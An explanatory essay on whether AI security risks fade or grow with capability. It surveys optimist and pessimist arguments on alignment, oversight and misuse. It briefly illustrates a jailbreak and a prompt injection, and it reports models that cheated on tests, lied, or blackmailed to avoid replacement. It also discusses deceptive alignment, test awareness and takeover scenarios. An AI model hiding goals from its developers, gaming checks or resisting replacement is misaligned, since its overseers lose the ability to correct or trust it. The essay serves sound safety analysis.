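# Will technical progress resolve the security risks of AI, or do some of them grow with capability?

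## The claim that AI risks are a passing stage, and how to test it

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and use them for many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software, answering medical questions and operating a web browser. Each system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run the model on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers whenever the output is wrong. This method works well, but developers poorly understand how the resulting model works. It also gives everyone the same abilities, so a system that writes working software for a small business can write malicious software for a thief.

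Some people think the security risks of AI belong to an early stage of the technology. They expect researchers to learn how to explain what models do, and developers to learn how to stop models from helping criminals. Others think that some of the risks grow as systems become more capable, and that incremental fixes may not keep up. The disagreement matters for what governments should do now, because waiting does much more harm if the risks are about to grow than if they are about to fade. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

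### The argument in steps

The claim that the risks will pass comes to this:

1. Today's AI risks come from technical immaturity. Developers cannot yet explain their models' outputs, and cannot yet train models to refuse harmful requests reliably.
2. Researchers and developers are overcoming that immaturity.
3. So the risks will fade as the technology matures.

Two critics of the claim, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), give a close wording of it in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where they describe people who believe that "rapid advances in AI will effectively reduce these risks". They also record a more careful version that is harder to dismiss: AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in disastrous ones, and engineers will learn from the small failures. They quote the example of fairness, which was researched heavily after someone noticed that AI systems were treating people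 unfairly.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only for the risks that exist today. A mature technology may bring dangers that the immature one was too weak to pose. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (Han, 2024), a speculative paper, forecasts separate safety problems for each future era of AI, so "stage-specific" there describes a continuing succession of risks. To show that AI risks as a whole are a passing stage, the argument also needs the premise that maturity adds no new risks as large as the ones it removes. Much of the serious disagreement is about that unstated premise.

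### The terms

*Opacity* means that developers and users cannot tell why a model produced an output. For example, a bank's model turns down a loan application, and neither the clerk nor the firm that built the model can say why. *Explainability* is the aim of giving people correct and usable reasons. The applicant might be told that a short credit history decided the matter, which counts as an explanation only if it is true. *Interpretability* is research that examines a model's internal workings to find out what it computes. Researchers might find a group of units inside the loan model that responds to the applicant's postcode. Some writers use "interpretability" to cover explainability as well.

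*Misuse* is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters in the style of a victim's bank. *Misalignment* is when a model pursues something its developers and users did not intend. For example, a customer-service bot trained to earn high ratings might learn to flatter customers instead of solving their problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is. Its definition of misalignment is narrower than the one above, because it requires the system to act knowingly, in a very broad sense of the word, against its developer's intent. The paper calls harm without such knowledge a mistake. Its example is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission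 line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

*Safety alignment* is training that makes a model follow its developer's intentions and refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on poisoning a neighbour's dog. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer the kind of request its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask for a detective novel scene that includes an accurate recipe for the poison. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an email assistant might open a message that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

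In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "security" only for protection against deliberate attack and "safety" for the avoidance of unintended harm. By those definitions, the fraudster is a security problem and the flattering bot is a safety problem. Here, "security risks" includes both kinds, because the claim that AI risks are a passing stage covers both and because they overlap in practice. For example, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car (a security breach) can cause a crash (a safety failure).

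Some evidence supports the second premise, as developers' defences improved in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) records falling success rates for prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues add that jailbreaks have become harder, although users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

### Four courses a risk can take

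As AI systems become more capable, a given risk may shrink unaided, shrink only with dedicated work, stay level, or grow.

When developers improve their systems for commercial reasons, they can also reduce a risk without any separate safety work. Mistakes are the risk most likely to shrink this way. A translation program that confuses the names of two drugs will do so less often as it gets better at translating. Shah and colleagues put better capabilities first among their remedies for mistakes.

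Misuse seems different, because learning more chemistry does not make a model refuse to help poisoners. If anything, it makes the model more useful to them until someone trains it to refuse, checks whether the training holds and repairs it where it fails. The risk therefore shrinks only with dedicated work. The hope expressed in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, rests on this kind of work, with many layers of defence before and after release, rather than on a single brilliant insight. Singapore AISI, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), asks for public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities, which would make little sense if safety improved by itself.

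A risk can stay level as AI improves because attack and defense improve together. AI systems help attackers find weaknesses in software, and they help defenders find and fix the same weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which side will gain more. If neither does, the danger to an average company may stay about the same, even though both sides have far better tools.

The difficulty of overseeing AI systems is the usual example of a risk that grows with capability. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. Shah and colleagues also expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems.

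Work on reducing one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its operator wants will also do so for an operator who wants to cause harm.

The claim that "technical progress will resolve it" can mean two things. One is that progress in general capability, which companies pursue anyway, will also make AI safe. The other is that progress in safety techniques will resolve the risks if enough people work on them. The first is a bold prediction, and if it is true, governments can wait. The second is much easier to believe, but it gives governments no reason to wait, because somebody has to fund the work and finish it in time. An argument is therefore mistaken if it establishes the second reading and then concludes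 that governments can wait, which follows only from the first.

### A simple model of yearly harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Adding the amount of use gives a small model. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

yearly harm = opportunities × failure rate × harm per failure

An opportunity is any occasion on which something could go wrong, such as one request to a chatbot. Suppose people send a system one million requests in a year, one in 1,000 leads to a failure, and each failure costs $100. The result is 1,000 failures and $100,000 of harm.

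Over the next year, engineers halve the failure rate to one in 2,000. The number of requests triples to three million, and the cost of each failure rises by half, to $150, because people now trust the system with more important work. The system therefore fails 1,500 times and causes $225,000 of harm, which is 2.25 times the previous year's harm (3 × ½ × 1.5).

Harm rises if the product of the three yearly factors is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Opportunities and harm per failure together multiply the total by 4.5, so for harm to fall, engineers would have to cut the failure rate to less than 1/4.5 of its previous value every year. That is a yearly cut of about 78%, or a halving roughly every five and a half months.

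| Case | Opportunities | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | × 3 | × 1/2 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 |
| Much faster repair | × 3 | × 1/5 | × 1.5 | × 0.9 |
| Slower growth in use, stakes steady | × 1.6 | × 1/2 | × 1 | × 0.8 |
| Use stops growing | × 1 | × 1/2 | × 1.5 | × 0.75 |

The worked example also shows how two honest people can disagree about the same record. Harm per request fell by a quarter, from 10 cents to 7.5 cents, so the system became safer to use, but total harm more than doubled, so society was worse off from its failures. The last row of the table gives some support to those who expect the risks to pass, because it shows that total harm can rise partway through a passing stage. If use triples each year until the fourth year and then levels off, yearly harm climbs to about $1.14 million and then drops by a quarter each year.

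The model treats the failure rate as a property of the system, which is reasonable for accidents but doubtful for attacks. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will expose accidental damage, but an intelligent eavesdropper can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Unlike noise, attackers adapt, and they can also try again. If each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If the failure rate is halved and the attacker makes twice as many attempts, the chance is still about 63%. With automated attacks, the second thousand attempts may cost very little.

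Averages also mislead when most of the harm comes from rare disasters. Yearly totals can stay small for a long time even when the risk is large, because the disaster that would account for most of the harm has not happened yet.

### Olah's graph of difficulty

People disagree about how fast the failure rate can fall and how much effort that will take. For misalignment, a common way to state the disagreement is a sketch by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Its horizontal axis shows how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe, with five marks from left to right: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the question, unsolved for 55 years, of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.) Each person's opinion is drawn as a curve that spreads probability over the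 marks. An optimist's curve is highest on the left, a pessimist's is highest on the right, and an unsure person's is low and wide.

The picture matches a division in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. These scenarios line up fairly well with the courses described above. If alignment is "trivial", the risk shrinks nearly unaided. If it is like the steam engine or Apollo, the risk shrinks with dedicated work, though the amount of work differs greatly between the two. Towards the right-hand end of the picture, the risk grows with capability unless someone finds a fundamentally new idea.

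The dispute is better stated as a range of probabilities than as a yes or no, since people rarely need to be certain to have a view about policy. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers current models pretty well aligned but still thinks it very possible that alignment is a problem on the scale of the Apollo program (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

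It is less clear what the axis measures. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an online essay, tries to calibrate it in person-years, using rough estimates that its author obtained from AI models. By these estimates, steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about two centuries, and rocketry up to and including Apollo took more than three million. P versus NP has so far taken only about 3,000 to 6,000, yet it sits to the right of Apollo. The individual figures deserve little trust, but the mismatch does not depend on their exact values. Beyond Apollo, the axis seems to measure whether extra people and money would help at all, rather than how much labour a problem takes.

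*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands the sketch into a scale of techniques, adds that more sophisticated systems are plausibly harder to align. If so, safety methods have to improve faster than the difficulty grows. The essay also notes that the misuse risk from a well-aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align. Someone who is sure that alignment is easy has therefore answered only part of the question, and should probably worry more about misuse.

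An easy problem does not guarantee success either. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, describes the steam vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove into a wall. Builders of steam engines could learn from such accidents, but AI developers who rush, or whose first serious error is fatal, could fail at a problem that is no harder. Some commenters answered that a fair reading of the graph already includes these risks in the difficulty of the problem. The graph is too informal to settle the point.

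### What each kind of evidence could show

Evidence should change a person's curve only to the extent that it is more likely in some worlds than in others. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which would make good behaviour in current models weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives 30% to the hard end of the graph and then observes that current models behave well. If such behaviour has a 90% chance in the easier worlds and an 80% chance in the hard ones, the 30% should drop only to about 28%. A good result on a test would lower it to 12.5% if that result had a 90% chance in the easier worlds and a 30% chance in the hard ones.

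Arguments from how developers build and improve AI can expose missing premises and give reasons to expect one course over another, but they cannot establish the rates involved. Unlike an experiment, a mathematical proof can establish that, for every system that meets certain conditions, the failure rate cannot fall below some level or no general method of checking exists. The proof applies to real systems only if they meet those conditions, and even then a failure that is unavoidable in the worst case may be rare in practice.

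The history of other technologies can show whether accident rates fell because machines got better or because inspectors, insurers and legislators forced improvements, and how long that took. This helps distinguish risks that shrink unaided from those that shrink with work. The comparison is weakest for dangers that adapt to safeguards, since the dangers of a machine such as a boiler do not adapt to inspection.

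Experiments can measure failure rates directly, and running the same test on weaker and stronger models comes closest to testing whether a risk grows with capability. But the results apply to real use only if models behave there as they do in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a low failure rate in the laboratory may understate how often a model fails in real use.

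Opportunities for failure, actual failures and real damage can be observed together only in deployed systems. The records are patchy, though. Harm from AI-assisted fraud and similar crimes is well documented, but systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. Incident counts also need to be compared with the number of uses, or wider use will be mistaken for greater danger.

Surveys show how informed people expect AI risks to change and how widely their expectations differ. As evidence about AI itself, surveys are about as reliable as the respondents' past predictions, which researchers can check once the forecast dates have passed.

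## Arguments from how AI is built and improved

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts well how a passage of human writing continues. Further training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. The company then releases the model, watches what goes wrong and starts on the next one. People who expect AI risks to fade and people who expect some of them to grow both argue mostly from features of this process.

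### Human values from human text

For most of the 2010s, researchers expected the most capable systems to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It was unclear how anyone would teach such a system what people value, and according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn it. Pre-training on text gave models a way to learn it, because a model has to pick up what people think of betrayal to predict how a story about a betrayed friend continues.

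Optimism grew from there. In August 2020, the essay *Alignment By Default* put the chance that AI would turn out aligned, if deep learning continued on its course, at about 10%. In October 2023, Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student working on alignment, argued in a debate with Liron Shapira (*AI Alignment Is Solved?!*) that imitation of human examples and RL on human ratings had probably solved the problem. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, makes a fuller case in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* He thinks models learn good and bad in pre-training and that further training quickly pushes them towards the good.

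One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. A trading agent built on ChatGPT came under pressure from its managers, received an inside tip and made an illegal trade. The agent almost never traded illegally when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, and almost always did when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted, a mistake he expects more capable models to make less often.

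Critics reply that a system can know what people value without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand honesty. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, points out that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. Training scores a model's behavior, so any internal arrangement that earns high scores will survive, whatever else it would lead to. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that served them well until junk food was invented. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that examines this worry, describes a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high scores in training but could lead to catastrophe when a more powerful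 system meets unfamiliar inputs.

The trading experiment cannot distinguish a model with good values from one that merely follows the clearest instruction it has, because both would stop the illegal trades when told to.

Evan Hubinger's estimates show the limits of the argument from human text. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls listing, at the beginning of 2024, three ways a model could come to have bad goals. He gave a 5–10% chance of a catastrophic problem from pre-training alone, 10–15% from RL selecting a bad character among the many a model has learned to imitate, and 20–25% from large amounts of RL on long tasks creating an agent with goals of its own. By late 2025 he had cut the pre-training estimate to 1–5%, a real concession to the optimists, but he had always thought this the least likely of the three. The other two arise during RL, the second stage of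 training, which companies are still expanding.

People who have studied the same models disagree widely about how close the models' values are to human ones. Hubinger thinks that what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want after ideal reflection might compare well with what a typical human would want. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* answered that Anthropic was no more than one millionth of the way to giving Claude humane preferences. Nobody knows how to carry out the reflection, so no experiment can settle the disagreement.

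### Learning from failures

Companies have improved AI in many modest steps, which gives reason to hope that engineers will learn from small failures before they face disastrous ones. Garriga-Alonso thinks this makes alignment much easier than people expected.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives evidence for this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning worried him. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He described his concerns in an internal memo in 2025, which he says has not held up well. Anthropic's main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to get the model to misbehave and another grades the result. On this audit, Anthropic's models improved markedly between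 May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. The remedies were simple, mostly extra training examples aimed at the fault, and blackmail and similar behaviour in tests fell to almost nothing.

Results of this kind led David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to lower his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. In January 2026 he cut it from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The publication Transformer, which reports the change, notes that a one in 20 chance of extinction is still far from small.

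People can learn from AI failures only if someone can see them and everyone can survive them. Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once models act in ways that researchers cannot follow, improving them would feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Hubinger makes a similar point about the bad behaviour found so far. These were easy cases, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words before acting and researchers could provoke the behaviour in invented scenarios. Success with them is weak evidence about harder cases.

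The audit's score can improve either because models behave better or because they get better at recognising tests. When Leike's team checked for the second effect, they found a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. After they removed it, the model became less aware of being tested and behaved better. Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, but he does not claim to know this about other companies' models.

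Whether people would survive the failures depends partly on how much stronger each new model is than the last. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso says progress has been extremely smooth. Hubinger replies that it is smooth but exponential, so the gaps between successive models keep growing. Another commenter asks what the units are. If some measure of ability runs 1, 2, 4, 8, the gaps grow on a linear scale, but every step is the same size on a logarithmic one. He suggests measuring how often people prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, and as far as he can tell, the gaps have not been growing by that standard. The objection is a good one, but people's preferences between answers are also a poor guide to danger. Neither scale measures whether people working with last year's models can still catch this year's model when it misbehaves,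 which would be more useful to know.

Optimism about AI risk can depend heavily on the expectation of gradual progress. In a 2019 interview, Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra effort from people who prioritize the long-run future. He expected problems to appear in advance and researchers to fix them, since nobody wants to build misaligned AI. If AI instead advanced in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with far less confidence. He said his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he thought gradual progress much more likely than a jump. Another likely point of dispute was whether researchers would solve the underlying problems or only patch the symptoms with fixes that fail on stronger systems.

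### The demand for safe products

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the argument that safety might take care of itself because customers will demand it. According to this argument, safety is one of the things a good AI system can do, and customers will pay more for it when the work is more critical. A business, for example, will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files. Rohin Shah applied similar reasoning to the race between developers. He argued that going slightly faster gains a developer a little power but adds a little risk of extinction, which is a bad trade even for a selfish developer. He said he would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if a small lead could bring decisive power.

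The argument that market pressure will make AI safer works best for faults that hurt the buyer. A fraudster who gets convincing phishing messages from a chatbot has no reason to complain, and his victims have no say in what he buys. Competition weakens the argument further, because a developer that delays a model for six more months of testing may lose customers to one that does not.

Barak's own objection is that organisations are slow to act even when everyone agrees on a danger. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. AI improves much faster than institutions replace old software.

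The required improvement may also be far larger than customers would ask for. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said in December 2025 that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. He thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect it without regulation. Transformer, which quotes him, does not give the calculation, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. A millionfold reduction in risk would take about 20 halvings, or ten years at one halving every six months.

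Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7%. If he is right, the size of the risk depends on a political choice rather than one made by customers.

### AI systems as safety researchers

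Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, but Leike thinks people don't need to solve the problem directly. He proposes building a model about as good at alignment research as today's researchers, making sure it is trustworthy, and having it do the remaining research. People could follow its work because alignment research is their own field. If humans could in principle solve the problem, so could a system that matched them. By early 2026, Claude was writing nearly all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

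The plan depends on people's ability to check the work. Some research has a clear measure of success, which AI can be set to improve. Other tasks, such as choosing a promising research question, have no clear test that separates good work from bad. Leike calls these hard fuzzy tasks, and *Alignment is not solved* also reports that his team made little progress on them, although much of its research on scalable oversight in 2025 was about them. He hopes to get around this problem by letting models try many things, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments many times.

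In a reply to his essay, a reader explains why repetition may not be enough. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of missing a flaw (an invented figure), all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. Ten copies of one model with the same blind spot would all miss it 20% of the time. The reader adds that research requires judgment throughout, even in choosing what to plot and which pattern to mention, so nobody can check just the doubtful parts.

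Hubinger supports the plan to automate safety research but thinks people still need to work on the hard problems themselves. They have to align the automated researcher first, which may require solving some of the problems it is supposed to solve, and they have to know the field well enough to judge its output. Barak doubts that there will be a period when AI can do expert safety research but companies have not yet deployed powerful agents everywhere. He proposes reserving a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power for safety at all times, instead of planning to do the safety work first and the profitable work afterwards.

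### Why oversight may get harder

A more capable system can do more, including things its developers did not intend, while the people overseeing it can check less of what it does. This is the main reason to think that some risks grow with capability, and the replies so far all stem from it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble particularly when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of actions open to them then expands radically and includes hiding what they do. A model that cannot write a convincing false report is unlikely to deceive its auditors, however bad its goals are. Amodei puts the chance that things go really badly at 25%.

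Hubinger concentrates on the second half. Developers correct a model by comparing its behaviour with a judgment they trust. As long as a person can read the record of that behaviour and recognise a mistake, developers can fix it and test the fix. When the work is too complex for anyone to judge, they lose that standard as well as the ability to spot faults. Rewarding work that looks good to the overseers would then teach the model to make its work look good, whether or not it is correct.

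He also thinks the kind of misbehaviour will change as models improve. A model trained on a vast range of text can imitate a clumsy robot villain from fiction, or its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so RL does not favour that character. As models improve, the character starts to earn higher scores, and a misaligned version of it would hide its aims much better than the villain does.

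His greatest concern is RL on long tasks, such as running a business for a year. The argument has four steps:

1. Such training is profitable, and it rewards gaining money and influence.
2. With enough of it, the model becomes an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents of this kind have a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise developers would change their goals.
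4. Once a model behaves well for that reason, further training on behaviour has nothing to correct, and the hidden goal stays.

Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that developers had not yet done enough of this training to reach the second step. The third step is open to dispute. One commenter argued that concealment wastes a model's limited computation, and that training would tend to repurpose the machinery of concealment for the task. This objection is plausible, but it may apply less to large models with computation to spare.

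MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the system has a hidden character. It argues that a system must keep overcoming obstacles to complete a long and difficult task, and that a person trying to switch it off is one of those obstacles. Developers therefore can't simply remove a separate power-seeking part, because behaviour that looks like a lust for power in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another. MIRI also warns that the first systems able to deceive their testers will be bad at it, which tempts observers to dismiss the behaviour as harmless.

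Garriga-Alonso anticipates part of this. The biggest objection he sees to his own view is that AI systems behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot, and that their written reasoning, when he wrote, was mostly honest and had never revealed a plan to take over the world. This is good evidence about the models of that time, but it applies to later models only if their reasoning stays honest once they can falsify it.

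Some forms of oversight may not weaken as models become more capable. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why reading a model's internal workings should get harder with scale. He expects a more capable model to be better at acting aligned, but not clearly better at keeping signs of the pretence out of its internal computation. A commenter replied that there is early evidence of models learning to manipulate their internal states, and that developers would encourage this if they trained models against such readings. Rohin Shah expected models to become easier to interpret as they adopted the concepts people use, until much stronger models found better concepts that people do not share.

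Experts disagree about whether humans can still oversee AI reliably. Hubinger said in November 2025 that people could still understand what models do by reading the record. In March 2026, Barak wrote in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that AI had arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep it safe. They may be answering different questions, since a person can perhaps still understand any one record, but no team can read them all. Barak considers the situation good news because alignment has continued to improve and models can monitor other models. He adds that this depends on models not scheming or colluding much, and that if they began to, developers would find it hard even to measure alignment.

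### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that people are not on course to align superhuman AI in time and on the first critical try. A try is critical if the system is so powerful that its failure would leave nobody able to try again. He allows that people might succeed with unlimited retries, as science usually does.

The argument supports Anthropic's warning that good behaviour in current models may be weak evidence. A system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to seize control, so testers would learn its goals too late. MIRI compares this with choosing someone for a powerful office by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. On this view, many of the problems would also be new because they do not arise in weaker systems, so a long record of repaired failures would be practice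 for a different task. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive response from governments, and want a worldwide halt.

Garriga-Alonso rejects the premise that one system could gain such an advantage. Leading models are expensive to train, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth. Each new model therefore enters a world that already contains others almost as strong, along with the companies and governments that use them. They can stop it if it misbehaves, so there is a long series of survivable tries rather than a single critical one. He notes that people once predicted AI would pass through the whole range of human intelligence in minutes, and it did not.

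MIRI's counterexample is Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. But a computer can play Go against itself millions of times, whereas much of the work of running a company or a laboratory can go only as fast as events in the outside world. MIRI accepts that experiments and other delays would slow a superintelligence, but expects it to find ways around many of them.

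A commenter on *The Problem* thought that if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became clearly superhuman, the question would be much more complicated and an AI takeover about three times less likely. That reduction would still leave a 30% chance of takeover for someone who started at 90%.

The answer to MIRI also assumes that the other models would resist the one that misbehaves. But developers train their models by similar methods on much the same text, so a fault in one may be present in the rest. In that case, having many strong models would be less of a safeguard than it appears. Gradual progress considerably weakens the first-try argument, but removes it only if failures are also independent enough for some systems to catch the others.

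### Between the extremes

Many prominent researchers expect neither automatic safety nor near-certain disaster. Barak argues in Windows on Theory that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Potential yearly harm is growing because the damage each failure could do is rising faster than the failure rate is falling. He lists vulnerability to attack, dishonesty and the gaming of tests as unsolved problems. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiment, and he has no hope of a pause that governments would use wisely. He worries most that society is not preparing for cyberattacks, biological threats or economic disruption.

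Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 co-authors wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, that some technical problems, including oversight and honesty, are unlikely to go away simply because AI becomes more capable. They were more hopeful about safety research, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

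Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think security depends more on institutions than on models. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that developers can build safety into a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a thief, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. They want governments to make society more resilient to unforeseen failures.

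This is a good answer to many kinds of misuse, and it makes the outcome depend less on a technical breakthrough. The evidence needed is then about how fast organisations hand important work to AI and how well they limit what it can do there. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, institutions have decades to adapt, and most of the dangers MIRI fears have time to appear in milder forms. If Barak is right about the pace, email providers and banks face a new kind of attack before they have dealt with the old one.

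### Chinese policy texts and scholars

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) comes close to treating each risk as a technical problem with a technical remedy. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, produced it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. The framework first lists the risks, then goes through them again in the same order with technical measures. Some of the pairs follow.

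| Risk | Technical measure |
|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning makes outputs unpredictable and hard to trace | Keep improving explainability and predictability |
| Attackers or careless collectors corrupt the training data | Use legitimate sources and filter out wrong or biased data |
| Software tools contain flaws or hidden backdoors | Track the flaws and repair them promptly |
| Non-experts get help with making weapons | Remove features open to abuse and trace how people use the system |
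| AI systems seek power and try to seize control from humans | Emergency management and control measures for systems in key sectors |

The framework pairs each risk with a remedy, and the pairing is strongest for familiar engineering faults. Its only remedy for the risk of AI seizing control is a general provision for emergencies in important sectors, which it groups with measures against discrimination. Listing a remedy for every risk can therefore make the risks look more equally manageable than they are.

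The framework does not claim that technical measures are enough, however. Version 1.0 adds rules for managing AI, including the registration of systems above a certain level of capability, and calls for continual revision of the measures as the risks change. Version 2.0, which TC260 released in September 2025, keeps the same overall structure but classifies risks more finely and grades them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that the new version also adds a mechanism for updating the countermeasures, and Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. These provisions suggest that the government does not expect the risks to pass soon. The framework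 is not binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the Chinese internet regulator has not rushed to issue new binding laws and keeps its influence partly through TC260's yearly updates.

Chinese scientists disagree much as their Western colleagues do. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares three of them. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", which says that safety and capability should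 improve equally, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. Both men assume that safety needs dedicated work, and Zhou's laboratory does a good deal of it.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, partly agrees with both sides. He regards poor robustness, controllability and explainability as defects of the present generation of AI that a third generation must overcome. But he also sees an inherent tension between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become more intelligent. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while they were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such problems.

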